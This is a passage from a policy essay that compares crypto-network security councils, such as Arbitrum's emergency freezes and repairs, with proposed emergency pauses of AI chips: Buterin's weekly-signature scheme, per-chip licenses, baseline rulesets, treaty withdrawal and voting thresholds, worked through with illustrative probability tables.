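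Those problems might be manageable if a council could repair a system without being able to override it, but the two powers are hard to separate. Arbitrum's council mostly makes repairs. In October 2025 it fixed a software bug about two hours after the first notice (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025). In May 2026 it took almost three days to fix a flaw in the contract that delays when governance decisions take effect (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). On October 2 it blocked new programs written for a part of Arbitrum called Stylus, for fear of attacks using AI, while existing programs kept working (채, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*, 2026). If the council lost the power it used to take the thieves' ether, it would also lose the power to make quick repairs.

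Most of Arbitrum's competitors have kept a similar power. The research group L2BEAT sorts layer-2 networks into three stages, and *From Debate to Design* gives the position after the April freeze:

| Stage | Who can override the network | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator, usually without delay | Those still under their operator's full control |
| 1 | A security council, in emergencies | All the major general-purpose networks, including Arbitrum One, Base and OP Mainnet |
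| 2 | A council that may only fix narrowly defined bugs | A handful of networks built for a single purpose |

Not all of these networks are moving toward Stage 2. Base announced an upgrade meant to bring it closer, but Scroll proposed replacing its council with a smaller group of signers. Even at Stage 2, somebody can still fix bugs.

Oliver, a contributor to Arbitrum's forum, thought the argument about decentralization missed the point. In *Security Council Emergency Action*, Oliver described the network as having "layered authority", with broad participation most of the time and concentrated power in a crisis. That is accurate, and it also describes most governments, but constitutions usually define when the concentrated power begins and ends. Oliver complained that Arbitrum had not clearly done so.

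### A weekly signature for every AI chip

Ethereum's co-founder, Buterin (2025), proposes an emergency power over AI hardware in *d/acc*. He would start with legal liability for harm done by AI and, only if that looked too weak, create a way to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. The cut would give people time to prepare if advanced AI started to look dangerous.

Each industrial AI chip would have a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, and chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Then the bodies could not keep one country's chips running in secret, because the published signatures would keep every country's chips running.

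Buterin sees this all-or-nothing rule as the main advantage over a shutdown by law, since lawmakers could exempt the armed forces and then others. He contrasts it with plans for one country to win the AI race and force limits on its rival. He would leave consumer hardware alone, so he aims for 90–99% rather than 100%.

Under the proposal, the chips pause unless all three bodies act to keep them running, so any one body can stop them by doing nothing. Aarne and Petrie worried that a single holdout could exploit this combination of unanimous approval and expiry, and here the expiry is only a week away.

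A weekly signature is also slow. If a body decides to stop the chips a day after signing, they will run for another six days. Shorter intervals would bring more accidental shutdowns. Suppose that each signature has a 0.1% chance of arriving late, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed every | Longest wait before a pause begins | Chance of an accidental stop within a year |
|---|---|---|
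| Month | About 30 days | 4% |
| Week | 7 days | 14% |
| Day | 24 hours | 67% |
| Hour | 1 hour | Almost certain, with about 26 expected |

A grace period would prevent most of the accidents, but it would delay deliberate pauses by the same amount of time. Designers could avoid that delay by adding a signed stop order that chips obey at once. If a state kept the order from reaching its chips, they would still stop a few days later for lack of a new weekly signature.

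Buterin admits the plan has holes and would only be a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. If a supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful as a laptop, that implies a tenfold improvement every year. A 90% cut in computing would then lose its effect after one year and a 99% cut after two. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest Buterin was right to think of a pause in terms of a year or two.

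### Licenses and a guaranteed minimum

Licensing each chip separately would let governments cut off only the missing chips, whereas Buterin's scheme could stop a secret data center only by stopping every other data center too. Each chip generates a random number, an authority signs it, and the resulting license works only on that chip. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, also mentions chips that would require a license only for training runs above a set size.

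But an authority with the power to stop cheaters can also use it against a single country. Aarne and Petrie warn that if rival blocs built guarantee processors for each other, one bloc could use deliberate flaws in the license mechanism to restrict the other's chips.

A flexHEG baseline ruleset, the permanent minimum of permitted computing, could soften either scheme:

| Design | If approval stops | Can it stop one cheater? | Can it target one country? |
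|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's signatures | All industrial AI chips stop | Only by stopping everyone | No |
| Device licenses | The selected chips stop | Yes | Yes |
| Either one with a baseline | The affected chips do only the permitted minimum | In part | In part |

The "No" in the first row applies to chips, but states would care more about their relative strength. Suppose one country has 1,000,000 AI chips, 10% of them older chips that need no signature, and its rival has 500,000, 40% of them older. The first country starts with twice as much computing power as its rival, but a pause would leave it with 100,000 working chips against the rival's 200,000. An all-or-nothing rule is fair between countries only if they have similar shares of exempt chips, and the treaty would have to count those chips first.

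How much a baseline helps depends on the emergency. If one international body withholds its signature to extort concessions, a generous baseline keeps hospitals and businesses running and removes most of the pressure to concede. If the danger comes from a widely used AI model that has begun to misbehave, a baseline that permits that model would keep it running through the pause. Designers could restrict the baseline to very small computations, but then it would do little for businesses in the first case. Buterin's exemption for consumer hardware works as a crude baseline and avoids the difficulty of building one into the chip, though it would not help anyone who depends on a large data center.

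### Who could act within hours?

Any government could order the data centers on its own territory to shut down within hours. It needs a treaty only to be confident that its rivals will do the same, and that confidence depends on who has to agree.

| Body | Needed to act | Enough to prevent action |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum's council | 9 of 12 members | 4 members |
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 members, with no permanent member opposed | 1 permanent member |
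| Buterin's three bodies | 1 of 3, by refusing to sign | None, since the other two cannot restart the chips |

The UN Security Council would be a poor choice for stopping a great power, because any of its five permanent members could veto the response to an AI emergency it had caused. China and Russia recently vetoed an American-backed panel of experts for sanctions on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

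Buterin's rule goes to the other extreme. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of falling under hostile control in a given year, and an 80% chance of recognizing a real emergency. If one refusal stops the chips, hostile bodies could stop them in 14% of years, and 1% of real emergencies would not lead to a pause. If a pause takes two refusals, those figures become 0.7% and 10%. Someone who expects an emergency to be catastrophic might prefer the first rule, but most governments would probably choose the second, because they would find it much easier to imagine extortion than runaway AI.

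Courts may also be able to stop the signers. Judges in New York and Abu Dhabi intervened after Arbitrum's two freezes. A treaty could give its signers immunity from national courts, but the countries where they live and work could still put pressure on them. *From Debate to Design* recommends limiting how many council members come from any one jurisdiction, since a court or government can more easily compel a council based in a single country.

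### Leaving a chain and leaving a treaty

The risk that mistreated users will leave restrains whoever holds a network's emergency powers. People who rejected Ethereum's 2016 reversal could keep the old chain, and users who rejected Steem's new management could start Hive. Both groups took a full copy of the record with them and needed nobody's permission. This restraint is weaker on Arbitrum, where users who dislike an ordinary change can move their assets out during the waiting period but get no warning of an emergency action.

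States can usually leave treaties as well. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after the required six months' notice. But a state can't copy AI chips when it leaves, so it depends on the chips it already has. Under a verification-based agreement, those chips will run anything once the inspectors have gone. Under Buterin's scheme or a ruleset-based agreement, the state would stay bound in practice until it could build replacements, which most countries can't do.

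Ethereum carried on without the minority, but an agreement between two AI powers ends if either leaves. A great power's right to withdraw from a verification-based agreement is therefore closer to a veto than to a fork. Small countries have the most to fear from a council that serves the large ones, but a small country's departure would restrain hardly anyone.

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it resumes, and should keep inspections going until the notice period ends.

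### Limits that might hold

Capozzalo and Russo want emergency powers to follow "rules, not rulers," with public triggers that anyone can verify, ratification by vote within a fixed period, and automatic reversal if the vote fails. They compare this to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading.

A circuit breaker needs a measurable trigger, such as a fall in share prices, and only some AI emergencies would have one. A treaty could allow a pause if most network taps failed at once, or if unexplained chip losses passed a limit. An AI system that starts to act dangerously in some new way is harder to define in advance, and a council limited to a strict list of triggers could not respond to it. A better rule might let seven of twelve members act on a listed trigger but require ten for anything else.

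Automatic reversal would have gone badly in April. Seventeen days after the freeze, the token holders had backed a plan but still faced a binding vote. Any deadline shorter than the full procedure would have returned $71 million to the thieves. It suits an AI pause better, because reversal then just lets owners use their chips again. The pause could become harder to extend as it grows longer, as in this example for a council of twelve:

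| Length of pause | Members who must agree | Share of a year's computing at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | 4 | 0.8% |
| Up to 30 days | 8 | 8% |
| Longer | 10, plus the member governments | No fixed limit |

Four hostile members could still order one short pause after another. If each member could support only one short pause a year, twelve members could order at most three, and would lose nine days of computing, or 2.5% of the year's total. A low threshold is tolerable when the harm it permits is limited in this way.

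These limits do not bind a council that can rewrite the software containing them. Arbitrum's council has that power because it has to make urgent repairs. An AI agreement could give a small council only the power to stop chips and leave repairs to the ordinary approvers, who would have time to examine a repair once the chips had stopped. KelpDAO's pause worked in much this way, since it saved most of the bridge's remaining tokens before anyone had decided on a permanent fix. The arrangement is expensive, as Aave's customers found when their funds were frozen, and it would not help with a flaw in the stopping mechanism itself. States would need a separate procedure for that, ideally with unanimous approval.

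Review after the event has a mixed record. The UN General Assembly now meets to debate each Security Council veto, but it cannot overturn one. Members of Arbitrum's council must stand for re-election to keep their seats. They may also be sued, and Binance has offered them unlimited compensation for claims arising from the return of its assets. Such protection makes it easier to find people willing to act, but it also makes them less careful. *From Debate to Design* suggests covering council members only for decisions within their written mandate. A treaty could adopt the same rule for the people who hold its keys, although a government that disliked a decision could still recall its own official.
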